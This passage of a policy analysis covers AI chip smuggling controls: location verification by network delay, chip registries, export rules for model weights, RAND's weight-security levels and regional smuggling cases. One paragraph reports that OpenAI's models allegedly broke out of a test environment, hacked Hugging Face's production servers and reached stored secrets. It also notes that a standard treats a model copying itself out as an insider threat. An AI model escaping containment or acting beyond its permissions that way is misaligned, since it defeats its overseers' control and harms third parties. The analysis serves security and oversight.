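The figures most often cited against Singapore are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to 2025 statistics that Tham cites, Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its revenue in Singapore, but only about 1 per cent of its chips were in use there. Wong says most of the chips never enter Singapore because companies there buy them and have them shipped directly elsewhere. If that is right, a licence requirement for shipments to Singapore will not cover most of the sales that made Washington suspicious. Those sales will need a licence only if the chips are going to another country for which one is required.

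The lack of reasons matters for deterrence as well as fairness. In 2007 BIS published criteria before it named any country, and the Emirates could respond by passing a law. In 2026 BIS imposed the licences first. Its summary explains how the Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list but not how a country can get off it. A government that wants to be removed has to guess whether Washington wants a chip law, a count of the servers, the names of the tenants or more arrests. Malaysia and Singapore are each offering what suits them, and Washington has not said whether either offer would be enough.

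## Chip location checks and chip registries

Malaysia is considering a law that would have its inspectors count the chips in new data centres. Several American proposals would give most of that work to the chips' maker or to the US government. This is supplier-side control, meaning control by the maker or its government instead of the state where the chips arrive. The Chip Security Act is the closest of these proposals to becoming law.

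### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covers AI chips and computers in two categories of the US control list and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The text that Huizenga's office published, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip.

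Congress has since loosened the requirement. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, July 2025) let the department choose among on-site audits, certificates from US companies that control their own chips, location checks over the network, and other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version allows a year instead of 180 days, and that it asks for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. The choice of method matters a great deal for low-capacity states, because audits would still require someone to visit every site.

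In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the text could come out within days. The Act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

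Another of the three bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would make smuggled chips more valuable, and so make the location checks more necessary.

### Measuring distance by delay

A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a cryptographic key that no other chip has. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the exchange takes limits how far away it can be, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second:

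distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, since cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay.

For the same reason, a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far from the server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the round-trip time one-sided evidence, because a fast reply does show that the chip is near. A useful rule would therefore require proof that a chip is somewhere permitted, rather than wait for proof that it is in China.

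The table gives approximate straight-line distances from a server to the nearest part of the territory that a check has to rule out.

| Server in | Territory to rule out | Distance | Longest useful round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | China (Hainan) | 1,850 km | 18 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | 290 km | 2.9 ms |
| Hanoi | China | 140 km | 1.4 ms |
| Central Singapore | Malaysia (Johor) | 20 km | 0.2 ms |

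If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is not in China, which is what the US government most wants to know. The chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore, Sumatra or southern Thailand.

Location checks are harder in countries that border China. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper about websites, cites earlier work in which the edge of the network added about 5 milliseconds of delay. That delay would increase the uncertainty of a location estimate by 500 km, far too much to show that a chip in Hanoi is not in China.

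More recent results are better where servers are close. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to within 79 km in a region with many servers, but an older V100, whose nearest server was farther away, only to within 298 km. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km) and calls this near perfect for identifying the country. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it is doubtful for telling Hanoi from China, because half of the results are worse than 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). Even that is too coarse to separate Johor from Singapore, or one data centre from its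 neighbour.

### How many servers, and at what cost

One nearby server can place a chip within a circle. With several servers, an operator can estimate the chip's position from its distance to each, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that search for the point that best fits those distances. For enforcement, one fast reply is better evidence than a position estimated from many slow ones, because the fast reply puts a physical limit on how far the chip can be from the server, while the estimate relies on guesses about network routes.

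The Foundation for American Innovation describes systems that use a dozen or more servers to check each chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. A network for Southeast Asia alone would need far fewer, but they would have to be in the right cities.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. This is cheap compared with training cargo officers at every hub, and the host state pays none of it.

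### What chip makers have built

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Google already tracked the location of its own chips, and researchers have shown a basic version of the delay check on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that the software is about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

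Nvidia offers a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, which monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The figure of 100,000 measures uptake and does not show how often the tool is right.

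Nvidia can still impose monitoring faster than any legislature can, because it decides who gets its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report in November that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Researchers are also testing ways to identify chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

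### Security, privacy and customers' trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said the company's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the requirement Nvidia announced two weeks later makes his account easy to believe.

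The security objection deserves more weight. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a way into the systems that run on the chips. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety lobby group, replies that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders the chip.

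A chip can send a signed reply without giving anyone control over it, so the objection is about how well Nvidia writes and protects the software. Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because Congress can amend the law after they have bought the chips.

Privacy is easier to protect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the chip measure its distance from the server and report only that it is in a permitted area. Even the ordinary check reveals little, since the operator has normally told its supplier which country the data centre is in.

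Some customers seem willing to accept the tool to get chips. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

### Registries, visits and random returns

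Location checks work only on chips that are switched on and connected. They can't find a server in an airport warehouse or show which chips an operator is supposed to have. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS keep a central registry of each chip's serial number and owner. BIS already has export filings, but these add up shipments over time and don't show which chips are in a building today. Only one class of approved foreign data centre has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

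With a registry, an inspector could visit a site, pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. But inspectors can be deceived, as US prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, so Avellar and Grunewald want them to test the equipment as well as read the labels. Video inspections cost less but make deception easier. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks continuously, video to follow up, and visits for anomalies and high-risk sites.

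They also propose that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. Meeting the short deadline would show that the chips had been in the country.

If 10 per cent of an operator's chips are missing, 22 random requests have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). If only 1 per cent are missing, the same chance requires about 230 requests.

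Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs that found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and 22 requests would equal about half that number. Small operators would notice the burden, because 22 requests would be roughly five times the usual yearly replacements for an operator with 1,000 chips. Embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff, so the proposal would start in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

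### Counting clusters under an international agreement

All of these measures enforce American rules. Some researchers want similar tools for an agreement in which states would limit or monitor the largest AI projects, including their own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates delay-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, though not very precise. A more ambitious option is to build a secure processor into each AI chip that could show compliance remotely, so inspectors would have less need to know the chip's location. Existing chips lack such a processor.

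An agreement of this kind would probably resemble nuclear safeguards. States would declare their large clusters, and inspectors would compare the declarations with chip sales and what they found on site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to consider all the information it had about a state's nuclear activities. For AI, that information would include chip imports and electricity use.

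Electricity use is a promising way for a low-capacity state to count the chips in its largest clusters, because the national power company already has the meter readings. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would use around 125 megawatts before cooling, which the operator of a small grid could not overlook. The 760 H100s at the US remote access threshold would use only about one megawatt, which is much easier to miss.

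The legal position would also be better under an international agreement than under US chip controls. Governments that joined would have accepted a duty to admit inspectors, and if China also joined, helping the inspectors would not mean siding with Washington. But no such agreement is in force, and the states with the most chips would have to agree to one first.

### What the host state still has to do

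Each measure leaves some work that the supplier can't do from abroad. The table is inferred from how the proposals work.

| Measure | Entry for inspectors | Legal basis | When a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay checks | None for routine checks | Permission for operators to send chip data abroad | Someone visits the site |
| Random returns | None | Customs clearance if the nearest US office is across a border | Questions to the owner, then a visit |
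| Registry and visits | US officers or private auditors | Consent to foreign inspections, access to company records | Police secure the site and seize evidence |
| International agreement | International inspectors | A treaty and a national authority | A formal explanation from the government |

The United States can refuse an operator more chips, but only local authorities can enter the building, recover the hardware or arrest anyone there. A host government that wants to help needs a few investigators and a law that gives it jurisdiction over the missing chips. This is much less than a customs service needs to search air cargo, and investigators could start with a list of serial numbers and the date the chips stopped responding to location checks.

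In the Megaspeed case, regular replies from Malaysian data centres would have given the police in both countries good evidence of whether the servers had arrived and stayed, but would not have shown who was renting them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the general objection that a GPU in Singapore has the same location whether it is serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

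### Old chips, false alarms and one supplier

The checks would come too late for many chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a CSET researcher, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The buyers of those chips are unlikely to install tracking software. Nvidia says the signed replies that Fleet Intelligence relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the H100 demonstration suggests that some older chips could take part if Nvidia supported them. This gap will shrink over the years as old chips wear out or become outdated.

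False alarms may be the larger practical problem. A chip can stop answering because it broke, the operator turned it off or a firewall changed. At a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent, 450 of the 100,000 GPUs now under Fleet Intelligence would stop answering each year for ordinary reasons, almost half the number of end-use checks BIS completes worldwide. With a million chips, it would be 4,500. BIS would have to ignore most single failures and look for whole servers or racks that stop answering together. Smuggled hardware is also more likely to leave that way. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS's resource gap would fully close even if it received the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 instead of a cut.

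The measures also make every host government depend on one American company's servers and one American agency's interpretation of the results. A state accused of tolerating evasion would have no data of its own to rebut the accusation. That could push some buyers towards Chinese chips, which send no data to American authorities, though the hardware is weaker.

Washington could reduce the dependence by sharing location-check results, along with its licence records, with each government for the chips on its territory. But the results would show how many chips each owner has, which is commercially sensitive, and BIS may hesitate to share them.

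## Model weights and the control of electronic transfers

A location check works because each chip holds a key that no other chip has. Copies of a model's weights, however, are identical and run on any suitable machine, so an inspector cannot use a registry to find out how many copies exist or where they are.

Model weights are large files, but they are easy to move. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit network link and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A transfer over the internet doesn't pass through customs. A file sent from California to Jakarta may travel through cables in Japan and Singapore, but the sender rarely chooses the route, and the network companies can't read the encrypted data they carry. The duty to control transit, which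 is important for servers, therefore has very little effect on weights.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing server. Police who seize one copy can't know whether there are others.

According to RAND, anyone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A chip shortage would limit how many people could use a stolen model, but a small group would need very few chips.

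### ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of advanced models to the US control list under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights.

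At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. A customer with 760 H100s, the limit under the November 2026 remote access rule, would need more than four years.

The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A Chinese company that trained a model of this size in a Malaysian data centre would have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to China. Enforcing this would have required someone to find the file on an engineer's hard drive or detect its transfer over the network.

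BIS planned to presume denial for most applications. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and that nobody could then easily stop the file from spreading. But companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could store weights without a licence almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries if they met security conditions. An American developer could therefore have run its model on its own servers in Malaysia, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Malaysian cloud company, and BIS expected to refuse such licences. Customers everywhere could still have used the model over the internet.

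The rule did not cover published weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed their risks, and it knew of no published model that had passed the threshold. Developers could also retrain a published model with up to 2 × 10²⁵ further operations, and sometimes more, without the rule applying to the result. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal it. Each published model that surpassed the previous best would therefore have narrowed the rule's scope.

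Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule that month and never enforced it. The bureau removed 4E091, the classification for weights, in its November 2026 rule and did not replace it. General US restrictions on weapons-related uses and blacklisted companies still apply to unpublished technology, so an American developer probably needs a licence to send closed weights to a firm on the Entity List.

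The episode provides no evidence on whether such a rule can work. It does reveal that an officer who found the weights on a drive would need the developer's records to know whether the rule applied, because the file doesn't show how many operations went into training the model.

### Intangible transfers under Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for controlling model weights is the control of technical data for weapons, such as centrifuge drawings sent by email. Resolution 1540 includes technology in its definition of related materials, so its export control duty extends to such data. The text doesn't mention electronic transfer, so each state has to decide how to cover it.

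Probably between 40 and 94 states, or a fifth to a half of UN members, have such controls on paper, though the number can only be estimated from the 1540 Committee's other totals. The upper figure is the number of states that had a control list for nuclear items in 2016. Officials need such a list to say which technology requires a permit, but some of the lists probably cover goods only. The lower figure is the approximate membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, whose members have agreed to control intangible transfers.

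Enforcement is weaker than this suggests, even in rich countries. For *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Bromley and Maletta (2018) interviewed licensing officials, companies and research institutes in the European Union. They explain that an electronic transfer may leave no clear physical trace, which makes it harder to prevent and to prove afterwards. Governments therefore rely on companies and universities to know the rules and police themselves. A careful company may have to record every time someone emails controlled data or moves it to or from a server. These records can reveal honest mistakes, but someone who means to break the law won't record the transfer.

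EU members also disagree about how their shared regulation applies to cloud computing. This matters a great deal for model weights, which a company may store in several countries at once.

Wassenaar members agreed on best practices for these controls in 2006. Under these practices, governments should define in law what counts as an electronic export and when it takes place, and exempt information that is already public. They should also help companies set up compliance programmes, require them to keep records of what they sent and to whom, and inspect those records. Governments need lawyers and auditors to do this work.

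Relying on customs to control electronic transfers seems unpromising. The ISTC, an international science organisation based in Kazakhstan, reported that checking intangible transfers by audit or after the fact emerged as the greatest challenge at a webinar on new customs technology. One of the speakers advises an EU-funded project on these controls in Central Asia, so some training exists, but it starts from a very low level.

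Leaked weights are easier to use than leaked weapons data, which affects how far this record applies. Bromley and Maletta found that leaked technical data often had limited effect unless experts and physical goods came with it. A centrifuge drawing is of little use without engineers and special steel. Weights need only ordinary servers and a competent programmer, so one successful breach does more damage.

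On the other hand, there is much less to watch, because only a handful of companies hold frontier weights, each in one very large file, while thousands of firms and universities hold sensitive technical data. The rest of a developer's know-how is harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of it can pass to an outsider in a short conversation. Weights are therefore the easiest of an AI company's secrets to control, provided that the control starts with the company and not at a border.

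### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale of five levels for protecting model weights, each of which includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

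| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary company security |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | All copies on a few monitored systems, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, guarded data centres |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
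| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

With confidential computing, the hardware keeps the weights encrypted except while a protected part of the processor is using them. This in effect ties the file to a machine, so controlling weights becomes a little more like controlling chips.

Limiting a data centre's outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are large. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days to leave, and someone may notice. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a large chat service, but images, video and backups need far more capacity. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, and some thought they would fail to stop theft and badly disrupt legitimate work.

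The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The disagreement grew with each security level. A few experts thought SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

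### What developers and governments had adopted by late 2026

Developers now broadly accept that they should protect model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists weight security as a common component of 12 companies' policies, including that of the Emirati company G42. The companies promise different levels of protection.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions, mainly to stop thieves who don't work for a state. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stronger security across the industry, roughly equal to SL4, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute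 GovAI, explains that the company previously promised to pause development if its protections fell behind. Anthropic now argues that some promises make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind less careful companies.

The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in 2026 that the leading companies were at roughly SL3. Some had added individual SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, limited outgoing traffic through its network settings, though SL4 requires the hardware to enforce the limit. This assessment is one commentator's, based on public information, but it fits what the companies have published.

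SL5 is still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published for a task force whose contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims for developers to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to counter an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connection and physically limit how much data can leave each enclave.

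Governments have done less. The United States has withdrawn its only export classification for weights. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US law that would treat the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. The two laws and the proposal all place the duty on the developer, and none gives a role to the country where the servers are.

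This seems to leave something out, because trusted outsiders were often the weak point in the known incidents. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone had posted it publicly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. They did not reach its weights, but a data centre operator abroad is also a contractor and could pose a similar risk.

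Attackers may also be AI systems. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. If those secrets included passwords or access keys, a developer can't count on its internal defences to contain its own models. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of disloyal employee, but leaves specific defences to a later version.

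### A foreign company's weights in a low-capacity state

Suppose an American AI company leases a hall in a locally owned data centre in a country with a computer crime law, a few investigators and no licensing office. The company installs its own servers, sends the model weights there encrypted and keeps the keys in the United States. Customers in the region send questions to the servers and receive answers.

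The table shows who would be responsible for each duty and whether the host government could audit it. Its entries are inferred from the security measures described above.

| Duty | Who carries it | Could the host audit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks, visitor logs, staff checks | Operator | Yes, by an ordinary inspection |
| Record of which servers are in the building | Operator | Yes, by checking serial numbers |
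| Limits on outgoing data | Owner, on the operator's lines | Partly, from the network company's traffic totals |
| Reporting of break-ins | Operator and owner | Partly, since it can't see what they leave out |
| Encryption and keys | Owner | No, though it can ask for an independent certificate |
| Control of who can copy the weights | Owner | No, because the staff and records are abroad |
| Police response, and restraint by its own agencies | Host government | No, the owner has to judge this |

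The host state can best audit physical security duties, which also matter most locally. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of today's AI chips don't design their confidential computing to resist physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also depends on the server's main processor. The owner of the weights is therefore most exposed to people who can touch the machines, such as the technicians who replace faulty parts. A low-capacity state can check guards and visitor logs with inspectors it may already have for banks or power stations.

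More inspection can also increase the risk of theft, because every inspector who enters the hall gains physical access, and the host's intelligence service may itself want the model. An owner would reasonably insist on escorting inspectors and keeping them away from running machines. If the owner lost trust in the host, it could withhold the keys and shut down the servers remotely, leaving only an encrypted file on the disks. That would work only if the owner acted before anyone tampered with the machines.

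After a suspected theft of model weights, local police could secure the data hall, interview staff and collect connection records. But the owner would hold the access logs, and the thief might be in a third country. Evidence moved slowly between governments in the Megaspeed case, and a theft of weights would leave no missing servers to count.

Until November 2026, US rules at least formally attached security conditions to weights stored in such a country. Now those conditions have to come mostly from the owner's contract with the operator and the developer's own policy. A host government could cheaply fill part of the gap by requiring operators who hold foreign weights to meet a published physical security standard and report break-ins within a day or two. The government wouldn't need to know what the model was or how many operations were used to train it.

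The owner could also avoid the problem by keeping the weights elsewhere. The cable distance between Tokyo and Jakarta is at least 5,800 km, so a question and its answer would spend about 60 milliseconds in transit, which a chat user wouldn't notice. Cheap electricity, spare capacity and data protection laws are better reasons than speed to host a model locally.

The strictest security would probably rule out hosting in low-capacity states. An SL5 enclave has no connection to the internet, so it can't serve customers directly, and the draft calls for building it to the standards of US intelligence facilities. Large amounts of data would have to move between sites on encrypted drives. Weights would then cross borders as cargo again, but customs officers couldn't tell what the drives contained by inspecting them.

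### Is control worthwhile when open models are months behind?

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download the open-weight models, and RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once it is public. Sceptics can fairly ask why a state with three investigators should spend any of their time protecting a file when an equivalent will be free next year.

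Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by training their own model on its answers. Guarding data centres does not prevent this practice, known as distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a US government warning that six Chinese firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

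But distillation is also evidence for the other side. Firms that could have used open models for free went to considerable trouble to imitate closed ones, so they evidently valued the difference. They might have preferred the weights themselves, which would have given them the whole model and let them remove its safeguards. BIS gave the ease of removing safeguards as one reason for its 2025 rule.

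The benefit depends on how far open models lag behind. If they are six months behind, a thief who takes a new model on its release day gains at most about six months, and one who takes it three months later gains about three. An attacker with a stolen model and no safeguards could still do a lot of damage in six months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. For biological threats, delaying access gives governments time to prepare vaccines and detection, which take longer than software fixes. The benefit shrinks if open developers catch up and grows if they stop publishing their most dangerous models.

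A short lead makes preventing theft more useful than punishing it. Singapore's server fraud cases had produced no reported verdict three years after the first alleged offences, by which time several generations of models had been superseded. A prosecution might deter later thefts, but it would not limit the damage already done.

The newest weights are therefore worth protecting, mainly at the developer's expense, and the protection can be relaxed once open models have caught up, as ECCN 4E091 would have done automatically. A low-capacity state has a weaker case for running its own licensing system for electronic transfers of weights. Its officers would have to identify controlled files without being able to read them or check whether they met the threshold, and most of the benefit would go to other countries. Checking the locks and visitor logs would cost far less and would protect the weights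 during the months when someone might want to steal them.

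## Where leaks are likely: a comparison of the cases

Goods leaked, or allegedly leaked, through every country in the table, regardless of its laws and staffing. The countries differ more in how their governments responded.

| Case | Law on the books | Inspection capacity | Gain from lax enforcement | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, 2003–2010 | None until 2007 | Low; the key find came from a foreign tip | Dubai's re-export trade | US threat of extra licences | Law within six months, about 40 firms closed in 2010, still a hub |
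| Kyrgyzstan, 2022–2026 | No sanctions on Russia, no checks inside the customs union | Low | Margins on trade worth about a tenth of GDP | EU visits, then a product ban and bank blacklists | Little action for four years, then over 100 firms closed or in liquidation |
| Malaysia, 2010–2026 | Strategic Trade Act, chip directive since 2025 | Moderate | Nearly $100 billion of data centre investment | US requests, then licences | Two announced seizures worth $25 million |
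| Singapore, 2025–2026 | Mature, but ignores other states' unilateral controls | High | Business as a trading hub | US licences, then a blacklisting | Charges against five people and six companies, no reported verdicts |
| Thailand, 2020–2026 | Act in force, licences for nuclear goods only | Low for chips | 750 billion baht of planned data centres | US licences | A $2.5 billion US case in which a Bangkok firm is a suspect |

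Outside pressure predicts government action better than any other factor in the table. The Emirates, Malaysia and Kyrgyzstan all acted within months of a serious threat to their trade or a direct American request. But each government took the kind of step it was rewarded for, passing a rule or closing some companies, and there is no good evidence yet that the flow of goods fell for long.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that it includes only places where someone discovered a leak. Other hubs may have the same features and no leaks, or leaks that nobody has looked for. Singapore may also look worse than it is because its police investigate and publish what they find.

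### Which features go with leaks

Malaysia best supports the idea that goods leak where each inspector has a lot of cargo to check. Even if its whole trade gap were smuggling, officers would be looking for only 11 to 24 servers a day among all the freight leaving the country. The search gets harder as legal trade grows, and *AI server supply chain expansion accelerates across Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026) names Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam as the main hubs of a rapid expansion in server manufacturing. Singapore and Kyrgyzstan are counterexamples, because the shipping papers in Singapore correctly listed Malaysia as the servers' destination, and many of the goods sold to Kyrgyzstan never reached a Kyrgyz officer.

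The October seizure in Malaysia involved free zones, and Dubai's role in the Khan network fits the same pattern. But smugglers don't need a free zone. In the case that US prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, the accused allegedly relabelled chips in ordinary American warehouses and declared them as "adapters", according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The risk seems to exist in any building where people can store and repack goods unseen, so closing a free zone would move the problem to other warehouses.

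Leaks often occur where transit law has gaps, as in the Emirates before 2007 and Thailand today, but Malaysia controls transit and has leaks anyway. In the largest alleged schemes, a local company bought the servers and then sent them on. This is not transit in the legal sense, so those sales would have been covered by a permit for re-exports but not by one for transit.

Hidden ownership was an obstacle in the Megaspeed inquiry, but smugglers in other cases had little need to hide who owned the buyer. In 2025 a lawyer told The Economist (*How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*) that Chinese companies could fairly easily obtain restricted chips by setting up local subsidiaries. A buyer with no plausible use for the goods is a more useful warning sign than hidden ownership. Prosecutors allege that the front in a Florida case was a realty company. In a California case it was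 ALX Solutions, a firm formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips involved. The firm later failed a US end-use check in Singapore. A bank or server maker could have spotted either company without knowing who owned it.

Customs unions were decisive in Central Asia and the Caucasus, but they don't explain any of the chip cases, because no Southeast Asian hub is in a customs union with China.

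Data centres with unmonitored tenants, as in Malaysia and Indonesia, leak computing power instead of hardware, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Missing hardware can also be hard to notice at these sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, although Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules, and servers in storage or in transit could account for part of the difference.

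Being near the buyer mattered for Russia, whose neighbours had the largest jumps in trade. It matters much less for AI chips, since Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand do not border China and air freight adds little to the cost of a $400,000 server. Business contacts, which Salisbury found important in the Iranian cases, probably explain more about where chips leak than distance does.

### The smuggler's sum

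The calculation for Malaysia weighed a smuggler's profit margin *m* against the probability of seizure *p*, but left out punishment. If a smuggler who loses the goods also pays a penalty *f*, measured like *m* as a share of their value, the average profit is

(1 − *p*)*m* − *p*(1 + *f*)

and smuggling pays as long as

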